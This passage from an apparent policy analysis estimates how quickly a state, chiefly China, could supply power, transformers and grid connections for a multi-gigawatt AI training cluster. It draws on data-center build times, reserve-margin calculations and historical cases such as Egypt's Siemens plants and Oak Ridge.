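The suit did little to slow construction at first. The site's IT power almost doubled between early April and mid-June, while the case was pending. A state that barred such suits would therefore have gained little time at Colossus 2, where the regulator had already waived the permit. It would gain more where officials insisted on a permit.

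### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is a better guide to building on open land. Its 147 MW first phase was running 13 months after the start, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The first chips arrived in June 2025, and by December the site had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and over 200 MW of computing capacity.

Colossus 1 reached about the same power in a third of the time. If fitting out the computer halls at Abilene took five months, as it would under Epoch AI's rule, about eight months there went into foundations, walls and roofs, which xAI didn't have to build.

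Abilene draws mainly on the grid, with gas turbines for part of its first phase. On January 11, 2025, Crusoe applied to the state for a permit to run ten turbines, and it received the permit eleven days later. Pandey and colleagues warn of waits of a year or more, so permit times vary widely even within one state.

Abilene's 13 months also exclude the time it took to secure the grid supply. Pandey and colleagues write that the large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush of requests. A developer who applies today joins a much longer queue.

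### Build times for gigawatt sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that the large American sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. This period runs from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or building work to when the whole site, including cooling, can draw 1 GW. These were projections as of November 2025. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026, starting with Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, in January. It expected Colossus 2 to do so in February and Abilene in July.

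Colossus 2 had the shortest forecast time to 1 GW, at 12 months, but took between 13 and 15½ months from the start of land clearing. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.3 between total power and IT power, a site passes 1 GW when its IT power reaches about 770 MW, and Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15. At least one other site seems to have reached 1 GW earlier, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1 GW for the largest cluster in March 2026, when Colossus 2 was still smaller than that.

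The lower end of the range should therefore be a little over a year. It applies to a builder who already has a large building, can rent or buy every available turbine, and runs them before getting a permanent permit. The upper end includes sites whose owners were in no hurry to reach 1 GW, so it overstates the time an urgent project would need.

### Carnegie's estimates of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100 MW AI data center takes 24 months to reach first operation in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Germany is the slowest of the ten countries they cover, at 42 months.

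The American figure of 24 months is based on Epoch AI's list of 23 sites, 20 of which had a start date. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators took an average of 13 months from announcement or start of construction to first operation (some dates are projected), compared with 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. The researchers raised these averages to 18 and 30 months after reading other sources and talking to people in the industry, because queues have grown and the list may favor fast projects. They then averaged the two to get 24 months.

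The five-month increases are a matter of judgment, but on-site power saves a year with or without them. These averages are much shorter than the five years that an American site needing a new substation and line might wait for the grid. Most of the difference arises because the averages start when a project is announced, which is usually after the developer has its permits and often after it has arranged power. The averages also leave out the ramp from first operation to full power, which the researchers put at another year.

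A financial model then puts a price on delay. It adds up the costs and revenues of a 100 MW site over 12 years, plus a resale value at the end, and discounts future money by 6% a year. The site is worth about $10 billion at the start, and a one-year delay costs $543 million. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer, because postponing the whole $10 billion by a year reduces its present value by:

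$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion

Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million, less than a one-year delay would. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the normal price for power if that lets it open a year sooner, which explains why so many accept expensive generators. The model covers only commercial returns. A government that wanted a military or strategic lead would probably pay far more to save a year.

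The estimate for the Emirates is more relevant to state-directed economies, because officials there can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Yet the country is only an estimated two months faster than the United States. The comparison is weak, because the Emirati figure rests largely on Stargate UAE, whose first phase Epoch AI expects to be finished around January 2028, and excludes possible delays from the war with Iran. But the American average includes companies that bring their own generators. The Emirati average is eight months faster than that of American sites that wait for the grid, and four months slower than that of American sites with on-site power.

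## What counts as spare generating capacity

The first of the four premises is that the state has spare generation where and when the cluster needs it. China has more than two and a half times as much generating capacity as its record demand, but that capacity includes solar farms that produce nothing after dark and power stations thousands of kilometres from the demand. By a stricter count, China's surplus on its worst evening is perhaps a twentieth of the gap between its total capacity and record demand. That would still cover a 10 GW cluster nationally, though many provinces could not power one alone.

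### From nameplate to deliverable capacity

Nameplate capacity is the most that a power station can produce under ideal conditions. Firm capacity is the part of it that operators can count on at the hour of highest demand. A coal plant's firm capacity is most of its nameplate, less an allowance for breakdowns, while a solar farm without batteries has none in the evening. The reserve margin compares a grid's capacity with its peak demand:

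reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

The amount of spare generating capacity depends on which measure of capacity goes into the formula. For example, a hypothetical grid might have 100 GW of power stations and a peak demand of 36 GW on a hot, windless evening.

| Source | Nameplate (GW) | Share that counts at the peak | Firm (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Hydro | 10 | 70% | 7 |
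| Wind | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Solar | 35 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 44.5 |

The nameplate margin is 178%, but the firm margin is only 24%, or 8.5 GW. The operator holds some of that in reserve in case the weather is hotter than expected or several plants fail together. If the reserve is 10% of peak demand, or 3.6 GW, 4.9 GW is left for a new user.

The lines to the site set a second limit. Suppose they can carry only 3 GW more at that hour. Deliverable spare capacity is the smaller of the two amounts:

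min(44.5 − 36 − 3.6, 3) = 3 GW

The grid has 100 GW of capacity on paper, and 64 GW of that appears to be spare, but it can support only a 3 GW cluster. A new line would raise that to 4.9 GW. A larger cluster would need more firm capacity or a user that accepts power cuts in the worst hours. At noon in April, the same grid might have a 40 GW surplus.

### China's power stations and its record peak

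Solar overtook coal in July 2026 as China's largest source of capacity and reached 1,310 GW by the end of September, according to China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局, 2026). Total capacity was 4,130 GW, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Wang, 2026, *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*). Non-fossil sources made up 2,590 GW of that (Lin, 2026, *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*).

China had an estimated coal capacity of roughly 1,300 GW. Two other figures constrain that estimate. Coal must be below solar's 1,310 GW, and the China Electricity Council, an industry body, expects coal to make up around 31% of some 4,300 GW at the end of 2026, or about 1,330 GW (National Business Daily, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*, 2026).

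Demand reached a record 1,560 GW in August, about 50 GW above the 2025 peak, according to Xinhuanet's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026). The nameplate margin is therefore about 165%. The next table applies the invented grid's percentages to China. These percentages are rough assumptions, not official values.

| Source | Nameplate (GW) | Share that counts at the peak | Firm (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,300 | 90% | 1,170 |
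| Gas and other fossil fuels | 240 | 90% | 216 |
| Hydro, nuclear and biomass | 580 | 70% | 406 |
| Wind | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Solar | 1,310 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 4,130 | | 1,862 |

Firm capacity exceeds the record peak by about 300 GW, a margin of 19%. A 10% reserve takes 156 GW of that and leaves almost 150 GW.

China had 167 GW of batteries at the end of September, which can run at full power for an average of 2.61 hours, according to the National Energy Administration. Spread over a five-hour evening, their 435 GWh would add 87 GW to the surplus. Record demand may also have come in the afternoon, with solar farms still running, in which case the evening peak was lower. But if only 85% of the coal fleet were available, the surplus would be 65 GW smaller. The national surplus at the worst hour is probably between 80 and 250 GW, compared with the 2,570 GW calculated from nameplate capacity.

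Low running hours at coal plants are another common sign of a surplus. China's coal plants generated 2,500 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026). A fleet of nearly 1,300 GW would produce that in about 1,930 hours at full power, or 44% of the half-year. The plants probably ran less over the summer than a year earlier, because coal generation fell by 4.0% in July, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September while the fleet kept growing.

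These hours show that China could get much more electricity from its coal plants over a year. But they are a poor guide to spare capacity on the hottest evenings, when most of the fleet may be needed at once. A plant that stands idle every spring and runs at full capacity for two weeks in August has a low yearly average but no spare capacity during those two weeks.

The average for all power stations is even less useful. It was 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). New solar farms lower this average even when every other plant runs as much as before, because they generate nothing at night.

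### The 400 GW forecast and the 80–100% reserve

The best-known estimate of China's surplus comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, whose analysts expect about 400 GW of "effective" spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centers will need (Murtaugh 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI*). The word "effective" suggests that they discount wind and solar. They must discount something heavily, because the nameplate gap is already six times as large.

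The forecast of 400 GW looks plausible as a national total of firm capacity above peak demand, since the rough count for 2026 is 300 GW. But it may not allow for a reserve, and a 10% reserve would take 175 GW if peak demand reached 1,750 GW by 2030. The forecast also doesn't show where the surplus would be, so we can't tell from it whether a given site could use that capacity.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, instead estimates how much data center capacity China could power. Its estimate for 2030 is 280 GW, more than twice the American figure. This is the firm supply available at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour from new and existing plants, after growth in other demand.

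Goujon and colleagues then adjust for the energy efficiency of Chinese chips. The flagship Huawei system in their comparison needs 2.5 times as much energy as an Nvidia GB200 system for the same computing, so 280 GW of Chinese hardware would do the work of about 110 GW of Nvidia hardware. They still conclude that chip supply, not electricity, limits China's AI data centers. The adjustment would be smaller for a state that had a stock of Nvidia chips when it left a treaty.

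Another claim often repeated in the American debate is that China keeps a reserve margin of 80–100%, enough to absorb a data center boom easily. That range matches the margin calculated from nameplate capacity in the early 2020s. At the end of 2021, China had about 2,380 GW of generating capacity and a record peak demand of around 1,190 GW, a margin of 100%, yet it had just gone through its worst power shortages in years. The nameplate margin has since grown to 165%, mostly because of wind and solar. Excluding solar alone lowers it to 81%.

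Grid planners in other countries usually quote margins based on the capacity they expect to be available at peak demand, so China's 80–100% and an American margin of 15 or 20% are different measures.

### Why some analysts see no barrier

David Fishman, who studies Chinese electricity at the consultancy The Lantau Group, calls connecting a new data center to the grid "a non-issue in China", according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026). Elon Musk said in January that companies would soon produce more chips than they could turn on, except in China.

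The strongest support for this view is how quickly China adds generating capacity compared with how much its data centers use. China added 543 GW in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for 6% of the growth in electricity demand in China between 2024 and 2030, and 38% in the United States. A Chinese grid company that already builds for steelworks, electric cars and air conditioning can supply a data center without changing its plans much.

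Chinese officials expect more demand from computing than BloombergNEF does. According to Wang, computing will use 800 TWh in 2030, which is an average load of 91 GW and around 6% of national consumption. BloombergNEF puts data centers at 2%. Officials expect computing's consumption to grow by at least 100 TWh a year until then, so planners are already preparing for the equivalent of a new 10 GW cluster every year.

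Recent summers also support Fishman. National demand set four records in the summer of 2026, and the National Energy Administration says supply was adequate everywhere. But that summer was a milder test of supply than the records suggest. Lin writes that eastern and central China were cooler than the year before, and household consumption fell by more than 10% in seven provinces and cities in the third quarter. The China Electricity Council still warns that some areas could run short at peak hours in the coming winter if there is a severe cold wave or a fuel shortage.

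### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 China had enough power stations but not enough coal at prices their owners could afford. Coal prices rose sharply while the state held down the price of electricity, so many plants lost money on every unit they sold. Some operators let their coal stocks run low or reported faults instead of generating. By September about 20 provinces were rationing power to factories, and parts of the northeast cut off homes as well.

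The government responded by raising coal production and letting power prices rise further. Plants under the main grid dispatchers now hold about 210 million tonnes of coal, enough for 35 days, according to Phoenix's *煤电发电量三季度同比连降，清洁能源填补空间，官方预计今冬煤炭供应有保障* (2026). A repeat of 2021 looks much less likely with stocks at that level.

The 2022 shortage came from drought. Sichuan, in the southwest, gets about 80% of its electricity from hydropower. In August, a heat wave raised demand while low rivers cut the output of its dams roughly in half, although their rated capacity was unchanged. The province ordered most factories to close for over a week. It kept exporting some electricity during the shortage because it had contracts to send hydropower east.

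Sichuan's neighbor Chongqing had similar trouble. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that before a new power line from the northwest opened in 2025, one Chongqing parts manufacturer used to expect power shortages in July and August, so it built up stock ahead of the summer and split its orders into smaller batches.

In both years the Chinese government already had the authority over grid companies that it has now. It could decide who went without electricity, and it mostly chose factories. A government could protect an AI cluster in the same way, though neighboring countries would probably notice the closed factories.

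Kuwait's government owns the grid and nearly all the power stations, and the country has plenty of oil. In June 2024 it still had to schedule power cuts of up to two hours a day because its plants couldn't meet demand in a heat wave. The government could have ordered electricity diverted from homes to a data center, but it had no spare capacity to generate more.

### Surplus at noon in the west

Much of China's unused electricity comes from wind and solar farms in the west. When they produce more than the grid can use or carry, the grid operator tells them to cut back, which is called curtailment. In the first half of 2025, China curtailed 6.6% of its solar output, up from 3.9% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Breakingviews commentary *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. In Tibet, the rates were 34% for solar and 30% for wind.

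Moving this electricity east takes very long lines. Wang reports that China has 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines in service, with a total capacity of over 340 GW. That would be almost 14 GW per line, so the total probably includes other west-to-east lines. Reuters reports a target of more than 420 GW by 2030. One of the direct-current lines runs 2,260 kilometres from Hami, in Xinjiang, to Chongqing and delivers up to 6 GW.

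A government could instead build the cluster in the west, and Chinese policy already favors this. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing appears to want data centers to use up excess wind and solar power. The largest groups of data centers are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where curtailment is high. Reuters notes that slow data links to the coast have left some western sites unsuitable for services that must answer users immediately. This matters little for training, which has no users waiting.

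Western sites avoid the long transmission lines, but they still need power at night. A 10 GW cluster running only on solar would need 60 to 80 GW of panels, before battery losses, because a panel in China produces the equivalent of 1,100 to 1,500 hours at full power a year. To get through 14 hours without useful sun, it would need 140 GWh of batteries, a third of China's installed battery capacity. A cloudy week would require far more storage. In practice, the cluster would run on solar by day and on coal, hydro or wind power from the grid at night, when it would compete with other users for the same firm capacity.

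The evening problem has grown as summer peaks have become longer. From July 29 to August 7, 2026, demand exceeded the previous year's record on every working day, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：8月7日全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高 达到15.57亿千瓦* (2026). By then, 25 provinces had set a combined 78 records that year. A province short of power can normally import it from its neighbors, but this is harder when most of them are near their own peaks.

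Reuters also doubts the surplus is worth what China pays for it. Electricity demand has grown faster than the economy in each of the past five years, according to the research firm Bernstein, so the country spends heavily on new plants just to keep up. In the first half of 2026, China started up 30 GW of coal power and retired only 2.7 GW, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). Reuters adds that the rush to build in western China left some data centers using as little as 20% of their capacity.

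By the time a country leaves a treaty and starts a buildup, most of the money for this spare capacity has already been spent. The waste is a good argument against copying China's approach for commercial reasons, but an idle coal plant helps a government that needs power quickly, whether or not the plant ever made economic sense.

### A constant load of 10 GW

A cluster that draws 10 GW around the clock uses:

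10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 GWh = 87.6 TWh a year

That is about eight times the likely power draw of xAI's Colossus 2 in September 2026. China consumed 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and the China Electricity Council expects about 10,800 TWh in 2026. The cluster would add 0.8% to China's electricity consumption.

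If coal plants supplied all of it, each would have to run a little longer:

87,600 GWh / 1,300 GW ≈ 67 hours a year

At its early 2026 rate, the fleet runs the equivalent of about 3,900 hours a year at full power, so this is an increase of 1.7%. Fuel wouldn't be an obstacle either, because burning 1.7% more coal each day would shorten a 35-day stock by about half a day.

The cluster's yearly energy use is trivial by these averages, but coal plant operators can't choose when the 67 hours fall. The cluster needs its 10 GW in one place and in every hour, including the evening of the national demand record. The table compares this load with the highest demand recorded in China and in three places that could host the cluster. Chongqing's peak is an estimate from Xinhua's statement that 6 GW covers about a fifth of it.

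| Place | Peak demand (GW) | 10 GW as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | 1,560 | 0.6% |
| Shandong, 2026 | 131 | 7.6% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 42.2 | 24% |
| Chongqing, 2026 | about 30 | 33% |

*Record electricity demand in China reflects strong economic momentum driven by AI* (Qi, 2026) reports that Shandong, a coastal province with heavy industry, set its electricity demand record of 131 GW on August 3. If the province keeps a 10% reserve, or 13 GW, the cluster would use three quarters of that reserve. Shandong could probably manage this by importing more electricity or telling some factories to stop for a few evenings a year.

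Shanghai could not carry the load without new plants or lines. Its own power stations peaked at 23.65 GW in 2025 and its imports at 22.01 GW, according to the Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026). Even if both peaks had come in the same hour, they would total 45.7 GW, and the city would need 52.2 GW with the cluster. The real limits may be somewhat higher than these recorded peaks, but the 6.5 GW gap is more than the whole Hami line delivers.

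Chongqing already buys about a third of its power from elsewhere. The cluster would need additional transmission lines with one and two-thirds times the capacity of the line from Hami, plus power stations at the far end with spare output.

The better candidates are regions that export electricity, such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. Their large coal plants are already connected to the grid and run in the evening, so a cluster next to them would need neither a new power station nor a long line. But at the peak, the region would have to send less power to its customers. If Xinjiang kept the Hami line's 6 GW for a cluster, Chongqing would lose a fifth of its supply on the hottest days. Beijing can order such a cut, while an American grid operator would have to deal with contracts and regulators in several states.

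Demand in the exporting regions is also catching up with supply. Lin reports that consumption in both Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang grew by 8.3% in the first nine months of 2026, twice the national rate. Some of their surplus may therefore be gone before a new cluster needs it, though China could build more plants in the meantime, which it does faster than most countries.

A smaller cluster avoids most of these problems. A 1 GW site would add 0.8% to Shandong's peak demand, 2.4% to Shanghai's and about 3% to Chongqing's. Shandong's peak can probably change by more than 1 GW from one hot day to the next, so a shortage of generation is unlikely to delay a site of that size there, as long as the local lines can carry the power.

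## Home-made equipment and government priority

Chinese factories can make both the transformers for a new cluster and the equipment for a coal plant to power it, and the government can tell them to fill those orders first. So the second premise, that a state can get its equipment without waiting in the global queue, largely holds for China, except for the largest gas turbines. The third premise, that a data center can connect to the grid without waiting years, holds only in some places. A Chinese data center next to a line or substation with spare capacity may need only about six months of construction, but the wait is three to five years where the grid company must first build a new substation.

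### Transformers and their parts

China has about 60% of the world's capacity for making transformers, according to an industry official quoted in Zheng's *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (2026). It exported 64.6 billion yuan ($9.3 billion) of them in 2025, nearly 36% more than the year before, according to customs figures in People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026). The official gives lower export figures of 60 billion yuan and growth of over 20%.

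Most of these exports must have been small transformers, because the average price was 205,000 yuan (about $29,500) and a large power transformer costs millions of dollars. That average implies about 315,000 units. The 60% share covers transformers of all sizes, so it is weak evidence about large ones. China's own grid is better evidence, because it has lines of up to a million volts that end at Chinese-made transformers. A 220,000-volt (220 kV) unit for a data center is routine work for the manufacturers of those transformers.

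Chinese delivery times are less well documented than American ones. Fayyaz's figure of about 12 months for large units in the Asia-Pacific region is probably the best guide. A large transformer takes 6 to 12 months to make, so a Chinese buyer spends at most six months in the queue, which is the most that government priority could save. The same priority would save an average American buyer about a year and a half. China's speed seems to come mainly from its many factories and less from the government's authority.

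That could change if Chinese queues get longer. People's Daily reports that many manufacturers already had full order books in March 2026, with some data center orders running through 2027. Caixin's *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) also reports that the leading makers' deliveries extend past 2027. A contract that runs through 2027 may spread its deliveries over that period, so a new buyer doesn't necessarily wait until 2028. But 12 months may already be too low an estimate for the busiest factories.

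Transformer core steel is unlikely to delay a Chinese cluster. Chinese mills make well over two million tonnes of grain-oriented electrical steel a year, probably more than half of the world's output. Five large transformers for a 1 GW site need at most 550 tonnes, less than three hours of that production.

China is less self-sufficient in tap changers and bushings. Chinese suppliers make tap changers in quantity for transformers up to 220 kV. For transformers of 500 kV and above, Chinese factories have long bought many of their tap changers from Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen in Germany and from Hitachi Energy, and have also imported high-voltage bushings. Chinese firms now offer substitutes, but grid companies adopt them slowly, because a tap changer has moving contacts and a failure can destroy the whole transformer.

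A data center that connects at 220 kV mostly avoids this problem, but the 500 kV substation that supplies it may still face it. A state could stockpile a few dozen of these parts before leaving a treaty.

### Gas turbines and coal plants

China's three big power equipment groups learned from foreign partners how to build large gas turbines. Harbin Electric worked with General Electric, Dongfang Electric with Mitsubishi, and Shanghai Electric with Siemens and later with Ansaldo of Italy. The Chinese firms assembled the machines, but the partners generally did not share the technology for the hottest blades.

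Dongfang's own turbine design, the G50, entered commercial service in 2023. It produces 50 MW, so a 1 GW site would need 20 of them, not counting spares, compared with two or three of the biggest foreign machines. Caixin reports that Dongfang shipped three Chinese-developed turbines to Kazakhstan in November 2025, China's first export of heavy-duty units. Another Chinese company first fired a 300 MW prototype in 2024. An analyst cited by Caixin still sees a technological gap in high-end turbines.

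Chinese companies also sell smaller generator sets abroad. Yantai Jereh signed a $182 million contract with an American customer, its fourth US contract in a few months. But Jereh builds its sets largely around turbines from foreign makers, who might have to stop supplying it after a withdrawal.

Coal plants don't have this weakness, because the same three groups make boilers, steam turbines and generators for units of 1,000 MW and more. A two-unit plant in China typically takes two to two and a half years to build, which is fast by international standards but about as long as an American buyer waits for a transformer.

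A government in a hurry would do better to take over a nearly finished power plant, which would come with its own step-up transformers and a line to the grid. In early 2026, China was starting up a gigawatt of coal power every six days, and Goujon and colleagues put recent additions even higher, at roughly 100 GW a year.

### What an order can do

A state-directed economy's authority consists of at least four powers, each of which removes a different wait. People who expect such an economy to skip the waits tend to treat these powers as one.

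| Order | Wait it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Put one buyer first at a factory | Time in the factory's queue | Making time, and any queue for parts |
| Keep exports at home | Queue and making time, if a finished unit fits | Transport, installation and testing |
| Waive approvals | Permits, hearings and repeat reviews | Engineering and construction |
| Cut off another user | The wait for new power stations | An orderly shutdown, and a line to the cluster |

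The transformer factory described earlier has a 15-month backlog and takes nine months to make each unit. If it starts two units a month, it has 30 orders waiting when the state asks for five units. If the state's order goes first, its first unit arrives after nine months instead of 24, and its fifth after 11. The 30 other orders are delayed by an average of 2.5 months.

The state's gain equals the other customers' loss:

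5 units × 15 months = 75 = 30 units × 2.5 months

Priority changes only the order in which the factory fills its slots, so the two sides will always match as long as the factory's output stays the same.

Priority also becomes less useful the more a government uses it. If the state put 30 units first, enough for six 1 GW sites, its transformers would queue behind one another. The last would arrive after 23 months, barely sooner than the 24 months an ordinary buyer would have waited for a first unit. Every other customer would wait 15 months longer.

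Keeping exports at home is the only way to save making time at a factory that has no suitable stock of its own, but the unit has to suit the local grid. The magnetism in a transformer's core depends on voltage and frequency:

B = V / (4.44 × f × N × A)

Here B is the peak strength of the magnetic field in the core, V the voltage, f the frequency, N the number of turns and A the core's cross-section. Designers usually set B at about 1.7 tesla, and the steel can't usefully carry more than about 2. Moving a transformer from a 60 Hz grid to a 50 Hz grid at the same voltage raises B by 20%, which would bring it to 2.04 tesla and overheat the transformer. It could run safely only at five-sixths of its rated voltage.

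Caixin ranks the United States and Saudi Arabia as the largest foreign buyers of Chinese power equipment, but both use 60 Hz, while China uses 50 Hz. Vietnam, another important customer, has a 50 Hz grid with the same 220 and 500 kV levels as China's, so a transformer on its way there might work on China's grid. Seizing it would drive away one of the manufacturer's customers and reveal that the state was in a hurry.

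### How many smelters make a gigawatt

Cutting off another user is the quickest way to free a large amount of power, and aluminum smelters are the obvious candidates. They draw a steady load day and night, as a training cluster does. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 13.5 MWh, so 1 GW for a year equals:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours / 13.5 MWh per tonne ≈ 650,000 tonnes

An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws 770 MW. Closing one and cutting a third of the output of another would free 1 GW, at a loss of 1.4% of China's production of about 45 million tonnes a year. Powering a 10 GW cluster this way would mean closing 13 such smelters and losing about 14% of production, enough to affect the world aluminum market.

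The United States has much less to cut. Its remaining smelters made under 700,000 tonnes in 2024, so freeing 1 GW this way would mean closing nearly the whole industry.

An orderly shutdown of a smelter takes days or weeks. If its cells lose power for more than a few hours, the molten metal and salt inside them freeze, and repairs take months. Many Chinese smelters run on their own coal plants, so the power freed by a shutdown would be at the smelter, and the state would have to build the cluster nearby or find spare capacity on transmission lines.

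Yunnan, a southwestern province that depends on hydropower, ordered its smelters to cut output in 2022 and 2023, when its reservoirs were low. Normally, under the Yunnan Energy Bureau's *2024年云南省电力需求响应方案*, companies volunteer to use less power at peak hours in return for payment, with rationing as a backstop. The province wants to be able to cut its annual peak demand by 5% this way. These cuts last for hours, but a cluster would need the smelter's power for as long as it ran.

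### How a large user connects in China

A company that wants to build a large data center registers the project with a local approvals office and needs an energy review from provincial or national planners. It then applies to the grid company for a connection. Under the national *Power Supply Business Rules*, the grid company compares ways to supply the site, considering state policy and its own grid plan, and agrees on one with the user. A user that connects at 110 kV or above must provide its own substation. For example, Huawei's cloud business planned its own 220 kV substation for its site at Gui'an in Guizhou province, according to Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程*.

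Guangdong Power Grid allows itself 22 working days in total for its own steps when a high-voltage user has one supply line, and 32 when the user has two. The longest step is the written supply plan, at 10 or 20 days, and the remaining days go to design review, inspections and the meter. An AI cluster would probably want two lines, which puts the limit at about six and a half weeks, compared with about two years for PJM's studies. But Guangdong's limits exclude construction, the user's own design work and approvals from other offices.

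Building a 220 kV substation can take about six months. Chindata, a data center company, finished one at Lingqiu, in Shanxi province, within that time and began operating it on February 13, 2023, according to W.Media's *Chindata Group sets a record in the data center industry* (2023). It supplies 360 MW, according to Capacity Media's *Chindata turns up voltage to 220kV to save cost and energy*. Six months was an industry record then, but Zhongyun Zhigu's *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026), an environmental report for a 150 million yuan substation in Datong, also in Shanxi, lists it as the planned construction time.

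Paperwork can take longer than construction. The first four digits of a Chinese project code give the year and month of registration, so we can measure the gap between registration and the environmental report. The table shows this gap for Zhongyun Zhigu's project and two others, by Volcano Cloud (2026) and Envision (2025).

| 220 kV substation | Registered | Environmental report | Gap (months) |
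|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano Cloud, Datong | September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 |
| Envision, Ulanqab | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 |
| Zhongyun Zhigu, Datong | December 2024 | July 2026 | 19 |

Some of this time is surely the owners' choice, since companies add capacity as customers arrive. If construction continued for six months after each report, the projects would take 12 to 25 months in all. An order waiving approvals could remove much of the first part. All three projects are in northern regions that want data centers, and local offices handled at least two of the approvals, so other places may be slower.

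In China, the longest waits are for the public grid that feeds the user's substation. Zhao, Fan and Han write in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a traditional substation takes three to five years, including planning and approval. In Gui'an, the local power authorities had to build a 500 kV substation to double the area's capacity.

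This is hard to reconcile with David Fishman's remark that grid connection is "a non-issue in China", unless the two describe different situations. A data center that can tap an existing line is connected in months, but one that needs more power than the area's 500 kV substations can deliver has to wait for another substation, as it would in Virginia. Fishman's view probably fits most Chinese data centers, which are far smaller than 1 GW. A gigawatt cluster is more likely to face the problem Zhao and colleagues describe.

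In Datong, data centers used more than 6 TWh in 2025, an average of about 700 MW, and made up 26% of the local grid's load. The total load therefore averaged around 2.6 GW, and a 1 GW cluster would add almost 40% to it.

Volcano Cloud plans to avoid part of the wait by first connecting its substation to an existing 220 kV line half a kilometre away. A permanent 21.5-kilometre line will follow from a 500 kV station that the grid company has not yet built. A state could start part of a cluster in the same way if an existing line had spare capacity.

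The government tries to prevent the mismatch by choosing where data centers are built. Since 2022 it has steered them towards eight national computing hubs, where new ones must get more than 80% of their power from green sources. Planners increasingly look for available power first and place the data center beside it. Zheng reports that State Grid, the main grid company, wants investment "moderately ahead of demand", and that China plans to spend 5 trillion yuan on its grid over five years. If the company builds substations before anyone needs them, some will have spare capacity when a cluster suddenly needs power. The government could waive the 80% rule at once, but a new 500 kV substation would probably still take a year or more to build, even with every permit in hand.

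### Siemens in Egypt

After severe blackouts in 2014, Egypt signed a contract with Siemens for three gas-fired plants of 4.8 GW each, at Beni Suef, Burullus and the New Administrative Capital. Together they use 24 gas turbines of about 400 MW each and 12 steam turbines.

| Date | Event | Connected (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Contract signed | 0 |
| March 2017 | First phase opens | 4,800 |
| July 2018 | All three plants complete | 14,400 |

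Egypt's program added its first 4.8 GW in 21 months and finished in 37. Siemens advertised 27.5 months, counting from a later start. Few countries have added so much capacity so quickly, and Egypt's government could choose the sites and the supplier without a long public process.

But Egypt didn't have to wait for turbines, because Siemens was already producing the model in series and the world's factories had far more capacity than orders. The program's turbines total 9.6 GW, almost half of GE Vernova's current yearly output. A country ordering them in 2026 would join a queue that reaches into 2031. Egypt also had loans backed by the German government, experienced local builders and a national gas network.

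The new plants still needed fuel, and when Egypt ran short of gas in 2023 and 2024, it went back to scheduled power cuts even though the plants were ready to run.

### Oak Ridge

The wartime uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, are a closer example of a government putting one project above everything else. The US Army chose the site in September 1942, largely because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, could supply it with electricity. By 1945 Oak Ridge drew roughly 300 MW at its peak, enough to run about 200,000 H100s today.

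The Army started building its electromagnetic separation plant, Y-12, in February 1943 and first tried to run part of it that November. Y-12 used power from TVA, whose nearby Norris Dam had been generating since 1936. TVA had been adding dams since before Pearl Harbor, mainly to power aluminum production for aircraft. The Army needed new lines and substations, but it didn't have to wait for a power station.

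The Army built a 238 MW coal-fired station for K-25, its gaseous diffusion plant, partly because even a brief power interruption could upset the process. Work began in June 1943, and the station was generating by the spring of 1944. It took about ten months to go from bare ground to first power, which is faster than any coal plant today, in China or elsewhere, although modern units are much larger and more complicated.

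General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could give his orders the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, but he still couldn't get enough copper for Y-12's magnets because shell casings and other weapons used so much of it. The Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnet coils instead. The rating put Groves's orders ahead of others, but substituting silver was easier than taking scarce copper from the rest of the war effort.

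### What the American government can order

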